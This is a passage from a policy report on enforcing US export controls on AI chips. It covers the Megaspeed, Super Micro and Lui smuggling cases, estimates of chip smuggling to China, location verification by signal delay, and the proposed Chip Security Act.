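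Prosecutors can often avoid the problem by charging fraud, which is a crime almost everywhere. Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, in 2018 on American charges that she had misled the bank HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran. She argued that Canada had no comparable sanctions on Iran, so her conduct would not have been a crime there. A Canadian judge rejected the argument in 2020 because the alleged offence was deceiving the bank. The case ended the next year when she reached an agreement with American prosecutors, before Canada had decided whether to extradite her.

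Malaysia does not forbid data centres from renting AI chips to Chinese developers, so it would probably have to refuse to extradite an operator who did so without an American licence. A trader in Singapore who lied to Dell about who would use a server would be easier to extradite, because Singapore treats such lies as fraud.

But a country that extradites someone for one offence does not usually let the receiving country try him for a different one. If Singapore surrendered the trader only for fraud, American prosecutors might have to drop the export charge.

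### End-use checks and the host state's consent

An end-use check is an inspection to find out whether a buyer is suitable or whether goods are where the buyer promised to keep them. American officers can visit before BIS grants a licence, or after delivery to compare serial numbers with sales records. They need the host government's consent, because a company alone cannot authorise a foreign official to investigate there. A supplier's auditors can usually visit under a private contract.

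Some governments allow these visits only on strict conditions. Chinese officials generally arrange and attend American checks in China, and Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval. In October 2022 BIS responded to delays by announcing that it would put a company on its Unverified List, which makes suppliers take extra precautions, if the host government prevented a check for 60 days. After another 60 days, BIS would start the process of adding the company to the Entity List, which could cut off its American supplies.

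Singapore is more cooperative, though it will not enforce the American controls itself. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November 2026 that the two governments were trying "to work out a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* describes this as a way to share information and help American officials.

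Wong said Singapore has "no control, no visibility" over the use of chips that its companies buy for delivery elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore welcomes genuine Chinese investments, but not abuse of its trusted position*. If the servers are in Malaysia, the United States has to ask Malaysia.

BIS also needs enough people to make the visits. Congress gave it another $44 million and provided for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. The Trump administration has requested a budget that would roughly double the bureau's export control workforce.

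### The Megaspeed investigation

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, shows how these tools work together. Megaspeed was once part of a Chinese gaming business, but changed its name in 2023 and quickly became one of Nvidia's main customers in Southeast Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates, according to a Bloomberg estimate cited by The Straits Times.

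The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over possible diversion of chips to China. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list without waiting for an Entity List decision. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the government has not explained why Nvidia did so.

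BIS agents carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed with Singaporean officers on 24 June 2025. The agents also interviewed Alice Huang, whom the American government describes as Megaspeed's chief executive at the time. Singapore's police had opened an investigation in February, but The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that Singapore first learned of the American interest in the company through the check. The police interviewed Huang the same day and took her passport.

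Singapore was investigating whether Megaspeed and others had made false declarations about servers that passed through the country on their way to Malaysia. To prove that they had, the police needed to know where the servers had ended up, and some of the evidence was in the United States. Singapore says that Super Micro, a server supplier based in California, gave it only "limited cooperation". Singapore also repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help but says it received little information, even though the United States was trying to enforce its own export controls abroad.

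In February 2026 Singapore concluded that it had too little evidence to show that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. It returned her passport, and she left the same day. The police gave her a warning, which is not a conviction, because they believed she had misled them about her role in the company. Singapore also barred her from returning. The United States had announced no charge against her, so there was no public case for extradition.

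Nvidia's "no sell" decision may not have ended Megaspeed's purchases. ABC Color's *Singapur afirma que sigue investigando si Megaspeed desvió chips de EE.UU* (2026) cites American media reports that Megaspeed bought more than $800 million in chips for Malaysia between July 2025 and February 2026. If the reports are right, Megaspeed could still get chips after its main supplier decided to stop selling to it. A "no sell" list does not bind distributors or other server companies unless Nvidia makes them follow it.

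The Commerce Department handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. According to Lau and colleagues, the *New York Times* reported that it did so after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the investigators. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

The two departments disclosed the criminal investigation in a joint statement on 16 November 2026. According to Business Today, they promised to act against any crimes that "may have occurred" but announced no charges against Megaspeed or Huang. Lau and colleagues, whose account covers events up to 1 December, mention no charges either. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and has hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance.

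A week after the joint statement, BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. It cited a significant risk of diversion, which is not a finding that diversion took place. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports that the companies now face a presumption of denial for all items subject to the EAR. Shipments already on their way could continue if they arrived within 30 days.

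One of the seven is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. Apex had prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia, and took some of their assets as security, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that the listing is a mistake. If Megaspeed failed and Apex claimed Megaspeed's servers in Malaysia, the transfer would now need an American licence.

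The listing came 17 months after Nvidia's decision and the end-use check. Politics explains the delay better than the legal standard does, since BIS could have acted on a risk of diversion without waiting for criminal charges. BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, and Reuters reported in June 2026 that the government was holding off on listing more than 100 other companies to avoid worsening relations with China. BIS listed Megaspeed only after the case had become a public scandal and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained about the delay.

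### Super Micro and Lui

Prosecutors have gone further in two cases with defendants in the United States. The larger case concerns servers from Super Micro. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a March 2026 indictment of Yih-Shyan Liaw, the company's co-founder, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. The indictment does not charge Super Micro itself.

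According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their final user, but a logistics company then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The Justice Department gives a value for the diverted servers only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China.

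The defendants allegedly deceived inspectors with thousands of dummy servers. Super Micro's auditors saw some in August 2025, and Commerce Department inspectors saw some of the same dummies that December. Surveillance cameras had recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial number labels onto the dummies. An end-use check can therefore fail even when the host state consents, especially if inspectors look only at boxes and labels. Switching on a sample of the servers would be a better test.

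Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four charges, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice. The court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027, according to 何. Sun's plea does not by itself prove anything against Liaw or Chang.

The other case, still unproven, is against Greg Lui, the Californian businessman whose alleged shipments through Malaysia and Singapore came up earlier. Lui owns Earthmade Computer, and prosecutors say he gave American manufacturers false papers about where the servers were going. In one order, he allegedly paid about $7.6 million for 27 servers with H100 chips, according to NDTV Profit. At that price, $300 million would buy more than 1,000 servers.

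| | Super Micro case | Lui case |
|---|---|---|
| When prosecutors announced charges | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| Alleged value | About $2.5 billion bought, including at least $510 million diverted in a few weeks | More than $300 million shipped |
| Who was within reach | Liaw and Sun, whom officers arrested in the United States | Lui, whom officers arrested in the United States |
| Who was not | Chang, whom prosecutors called a fugitive, and the buyers in China | The buyers in China; prosecutors have not named Lui's alleged partners |
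| Servers reported recovered | None | None |

The defendants' location mattered more than their nationality. Sun and Chang are both Taiwanese citizens, but Sun was in the United States when prosecutors unsealed the indictment. Chang had still not appeared in court by October. If he is in Taiwan, the United States has no treaty under which it can demand his extradition, though Taiwanese prosecutors could bring their own case.

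### Who has been caught, and what has come back

According to the joint statement on Megaspeed, American prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. That figure does not show how many people were convicted or how much smuggling goes undetected. In the cases described here, most of the people in custody were living in the United States or had travelled there, and the companies that paid large penalties had American businesses to protect.

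Foreign buyers have been much harder to reach. BIS can put them on the Entity List, but a buyer that already relies on smugglers may lose little from being refused a licence. Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, which may make a large cluster harder to run, but the chips still work.

The chips that officers have stopped were still in transit. In a Florida case, prosecutors say a group using a fake property company sent 400 A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. Officers disrupted two later attempts, and the government is seeking forfeiture of 50 H200s from one of them. In Operation Gatekeeper, officers also stopped chips before they left the United States. None of these cases includes a report of officers recovering chips from their final users in China.

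An American court can order the forfeiture of property abroad, but the authorities in that country have to seize it. China has no reason to take servers from its own companies to enforce a law it rejects. Seizure is more likely for servers that remain in Malaysia, but only if the operator has broken Malaysian law.

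## How many chips escape the controls, and would tracking change that

Each view of who should stop AI chips depends on an assumption about how many get through. If smugglers move a few thousand a year, governments can reasonably rely on customs searches and occasional prosecutions. If they move hundreds of thousands, supporters of wider powers can say that those tools are too weak, and opponents can say that the controls burden honest traders without keeping chips from China. Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so the published totals are estimates from court papers, news reports and online sales listings.

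### Estimates of smuggling to China

The most detailed estimate of AI chip smuggling into China is in *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. It puts the total smuggled by the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (H100e), with 90% confidence. One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The median estimate is 660,000 H100e, or about 466,000 actual chips. That would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power, and about as much as the American developer xAI had at the time.

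Epoch made the estimate in two ways. The first starts with chips leaving the legal trade. Epoch added up the cases alleged in indictments and news investigations, excluding attempts known to have failed, and got about 282,000 H100e. It lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The median result was about 530,000 H100e.

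The second method estimates sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who deal directly with smugglers. The median estimate was about 700,000. Epoch then combined the results of both methods, giving more weight to the first.

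The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists have detected between 10% and 80% of it, though a note in the same report gives 60% as the upper end. Its median of 25% draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling. If 150,000 H100e of the alleged total reached China, the true total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 1.5 million at 10%.

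*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), an earlier report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Its model covers two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, buy chips in bulk and send some of them on. The inputs came largely from reporting by six news outlets. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though it calls those data patchy and probably unreliable.

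| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips |
| ChinaTalk's 2025 projection added to the 2024 figure | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million H100e |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e |

The three estimates broadly agree, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks. ChinaTalk built its projection on the 2024 model, and Epoch took much of its method for estimating sales inside China from that model. The estimates also rely on many of the same news stories.

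Trade statistics are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. But two countries' figures for the same trade often differ for reasons other than smuggling, such as how each country counts goods made elsewhere. The figures also include servers without controlled chips.

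These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and they are of limited use for estimating smuggling in 2026. Smuggling grew in 2025 partly because the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China, and buyers looked for replacements. Since then, the United States has eased some licensing, and prosecutors have broken up several large smuggling operations.

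### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia has long played down chip diversion. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. By October 2026 the company had retreated from that position, describing the diversion that authorities and the media had found as insignificant compared with the computing power China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

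If the allegations are right, the cases on Epoch's list alone add up to about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself. But most of those cases remain unproven, and two of them, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of the total. Without them, the total falls to about 30,000 H100 equivalents.

The Megaspeed figure is particularly uncertain. Reporters found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and that Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch lists the missing 50,000 as possible diversion, but its model allows for the possibility that none, some or all of them went to China. The missing chips could also be in storage or at a site Nvidia did not visit.

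There is much less direct evidence of chips reaching their final users. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records to trace at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. This count excludes private companies, which probably buy far more but don't have to publish their purchases in the same way.

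The evidence therefore supports a total well above the few thousand chips in concluded court cases, but it doesn't show whether smuggling supplies a tenth of China's computing power or half.

### Why seizures do not give a detection rate

In the cases described earlier, officers stopped 863 chips in New Jersey and Florida and 158 servers in Malaysia and Taiwan. If each server held eight chips, the total is about 2,100 chips, or less than 0.5% of Epoch's median estimate of 466,000. That share does not establish that smugglers have a 99.5% chance of success.

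The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. Some of the seizures took place in 2026, after the period the estimate covers. Malaysia has not disclosed what chips it found or where they were going. The 466,000 figure also excludes the seized chips, because they never reached China.

Investigators also detect some smuggling too late to intercept the chips. When they catch a smuggler, they can use his bank records and messages to uncover shipments from years before. Those shipments count as detected, even though the chips are gone. For example, Epoch counts 1,776 of the chips in the Hao Global case as having reached China, based on the plea agreement.

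Dividing the alleged 282,000 H100e by Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 gives 43%, but this isn't a detection rate either. Epoch had to assume a detection rate to calculate the 660,000, so the 43% partly reflects that assumption. Measuring the rate would require an independent count, such as a check on a random sample of exported chips.

### How a signal's delay limits a chip's distance

Location verification means checking where a chip is after its sale. One method measures how long the chip takes to answer a message from a landmark server, a trusted computer in a known place. Modern AI chips each contain a unique cryptographic key, a secret number that lets the chip prove its identity. The chip sends back a reply that only its key could have produced, and the server records how long the reply took.

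No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The chip's greatest possible distance is therefore:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most about 1,500 km away, because light travels about 3,000 km in that time and the signal has to go both ways. Light in optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. The chip is usually closer still, since cables rarely run straight and the chip takes time to respond.

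Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur and the chip replies within 10 milliseconds. The chip can't be in mainland China or Hainan, which are more than 1,800 km away, but it could still be outside Malaysia, because Singapore and Bangkok are within 1,500 km. Replies to several servers can narrow the area. The timing has to be much tighter near a border. Taipei is less than 200 km from the Chinese coast, so a server there would need a reply within about a millisecond to rule out the mainland.

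A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. No reply could mean that somebody has smuggled the chip, or that it is broken, switched off or still in its box.

Even a perfectly accurate location check shows only where the chip was at that moment. It doesn't identify the chip's owner, its user or the model it is training. The hypothetical Malaysian data centre could pass every check while renting all its chips to a developer in Beijing.

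### Cost and readiness

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, concluded in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that software-only location verification was feasible and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. More recently, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimated in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the chip software would cost under $1 million and a network of landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million is less than the value of one of the Malaysian seizures.

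Parts of the technology are already in use. Google tracks its own AI chips for security, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that data centres can use to monitor their chips. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes it as an optional update that can use signal delays to indicate which country a chip is in.

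Nvidia made the tool compulsory for some customers on 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified in Congress. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that certain specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States must use it to show which chips they have, and where, for Commerce Department audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 processors, which is a useful start. Those processors probably don't include smuggled chips, and it is unclear how many older chips the requirement will reach.

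### Other ways to check

Avellar and Grunewald compare ten checks that companies or governments could introduce within about a year. Erich Grunewald also helped build the 2024 smuggling model, so the same small group of researchers has shaped both the estimates and the proposed remedies. The ratings below are the two researchers' judgements, not test results.

| Check | What it can show | Rated effectiveness |
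|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Whether the papers agree on where chips went | Low |
| Visiting the data centre | Whether the right chips are there and working | High |
| Inspecting by live video | Much the same, more cheaply but less reliably | Medium |
| Asking for a chip at random | Whether the owner can produce it quickly | High |
| Measuring signal delay | How far a running chip can be from a server | High |
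| Checking customers' identity | Who owns or controls the buyer | Medium |
| Comparing the declared use with the buyer's business | Whether the declared use is plausible | Low |
| Auditing cloud capacity | How much computing power each customer receives | Medium |

The random request needs the least technology. BIS would pick a serial number from a register, and the owner would have to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who had sold the chip to China would struggle to get it back in time. Data centres already replace faulty chips, about nine in every 2,000 each year according to one study, so an occasional request should not disrupt them much. BIS would first need the register, and the embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

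Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining the methods. Signal delays could provide continuous monitoring, and a suspicious result could prompt a video inspection or a visit. They acknowledge that every method can be evaded and that the delay method doesn't work during shipping, before the chips are connected. That is a serious gap, because many alleged smugglers redirected servers before they reached the declared data centre. The delay method could still show that the expected chips had never come online there.

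Monitoring what chips do is harder than locating them. Ansari's 2026 taxonomy sorts 20 hardware controls into four groups, from those companies could deploy now to speculative ideas. Ansari considers billing records and rough power measurements ready to use, at least where the operator cooperates. When operators cooperated, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who want to conceal their work.

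A meter inside the chip that counted its calculations would be more direct, but it still needs research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the meter, and another four years before enough chips had one. Over that time, more countries may learn to make advanced chips. If they do, the few companies that now dominate production would lose their power to set the terms. He argues that designers should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic.

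### What the Chip Security Act would require

Congress is close to making some form of location check compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga offered one of its several versions in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone had illegally diverted the chip to China or another country of concern.

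The amendment allows for electronic tracking, regular audits at the data centre, or sworn statements from American companies that keep continuous control of their chips. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It would publish its plans within 210 days and draft rules within 270.

The amendment would also let the department keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. If a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, the company might have to tell BIS after a reasonable time for repairs. Breaching the requirements would violate ECRA. The department could waive them if, among other conditions, they placed too great a burden on American competitiveness.

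The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Like the AI Overwatch Act, the bill is due to go into the final defence package, which had not become law by 4 December. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, describes the version in the package as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, but its wording could differ from the June amendment.

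If the bill passes in December on the June timetable, the requirement would be due by December 2027. It would apply to exports after that, so it would do little about the chips already in China.

### Objections on security, privacy and trust

The chip industry first objected that the technology might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements potentially unworkable, according to Infobae. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could comply, though they never put it in writing and the company has not confirmed his account. Nvidia has since weakened the objection by requiring customers to use its own tool. Trade associations can still argue that a system for 100,000 chips may not work for millions.

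The security objection is more serious. In August 2025 Nvidia argued that no secret backdoor, or hidden way into a chip, is a good one, because hackers could find it too. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) notes that the bill did not require a kill switch, a way to disable a chip remotely. Software can also check a chip's location openly if the owner has installed it and outside experts have examined it.

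The June amendment doesn't entirely remove the concern. It states that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch or changes to the physical chip, but that is weaker than banning such requirements. Another provision requires the department to study ways to prevent "unauthorized use" and lets it require stronger mechanisms later, so a foreign buyer could reasonably wonder what those would be.

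Supporters have a good answer to part of the privacy objection. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* points out that a check can confirm a chip's location without monitoring what the user does. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, complained in DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that a version of the bill mentioned checks on the tasks that chips perform, but the June amendment doesn't mention them. A register of every chip's location and user would still give Washington a detailed picture of foreign companies' computing power, which many would consider a business secret.

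Suspicion alone may damage trust. In the summer of 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. *Nvidia warns of disaster* reports that Nvidia denied building in such features. Beijing has its own reasons for discouraging American chips, but allies could have similar doubts, especially if their law restricts sending data abroad. The amendment tells the department to take such laws into account and to consider whether countries could receive chips under easier export rules if the chips had security mechanisms, which would give buyers something in return.

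Supporters don't claim that the checks would catch everyone. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are less secure than a mechanism built into the hardware, but expects them to deter smugglers, particularly those supplying large data centres. Focusing on large data centres is sensible, since the two cases that dominate Epoch's list involve tens of thousands of chips each. A check on all of Megaspeed's processors could have quickly shown how many were running in Malaysia, though such checks would do less to stop a trader carrying chips in a suitcase.

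### Paying people to report smuggling

Informants can reveal a smuggling plan before any chip is switched on, as they did in Operation Gatekeeper. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill the Senate passed in May 2026, would create a programme at BIS to reward people who report export violations.

CNAS recommended a programme to pay informants, like the one at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator. The commission gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. It has paid more than $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies penalties of $7 billion to $22 billion. At those rates, a tip that led to a penalty as large as the $252 million one against Applied Materials would earn $25 million to $76 million.

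Such rewards would suit BIS, which has few investigators. The think tank calculated that smugglers had probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than twice what BIS spent on enforcement in a year. But an informant promised a share of the penalty would get little if the smuggler were a shell company with no money. The programme would work best against large companies with American assets, whose employees may know where the chips are going. American employment law would also give little protection to an informant in Malaysia or China.

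### Knowing where a chip is and being allowed to act

If a location check showed that a server licensed for Malaysia was running in Shenzhen, BIS could refuse the buyer's next licence or put the buyer on the Entity List, and prosecutors could use the result as evidence against an exporter who had lied. But the result would not give American officers any right to seize the server in China.

A chip that stops responding could justify questions or an inspection, and perhaps a pause in deliveries. But it would be weak grounds for seizing a whole shipment and could not prove a crime by itself.

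The location check may raise its own question of jurisdiction. When a Malaysian company agrees by contract to let Nvidia locate the company's chips, the check resembles any other supplier audit. If the United States ordered the check against the company's wishes, Malaysia could object that a foreign government was conducting an inspection on its territory without permission. Congress cannot give that permission on Malaysia's behalf, even though the amendment lets the Commerce Secretary verify the location of chips abroad in whatever way the Secretary considers appropriate.

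Disabling a chip would go further. Foster plans to propose next year that companies need a licence to operate advanced chips, and that each chip verify its licence before connecting. The US government could then stop a server in Malaysia by withholding the licence, without sending anyone there. Malaysia could argue that this was an exercise of American power in Malaysian territory. The *Lotus* judgment concerned an arrest in a port and doesn't settle whether that argument would be right.
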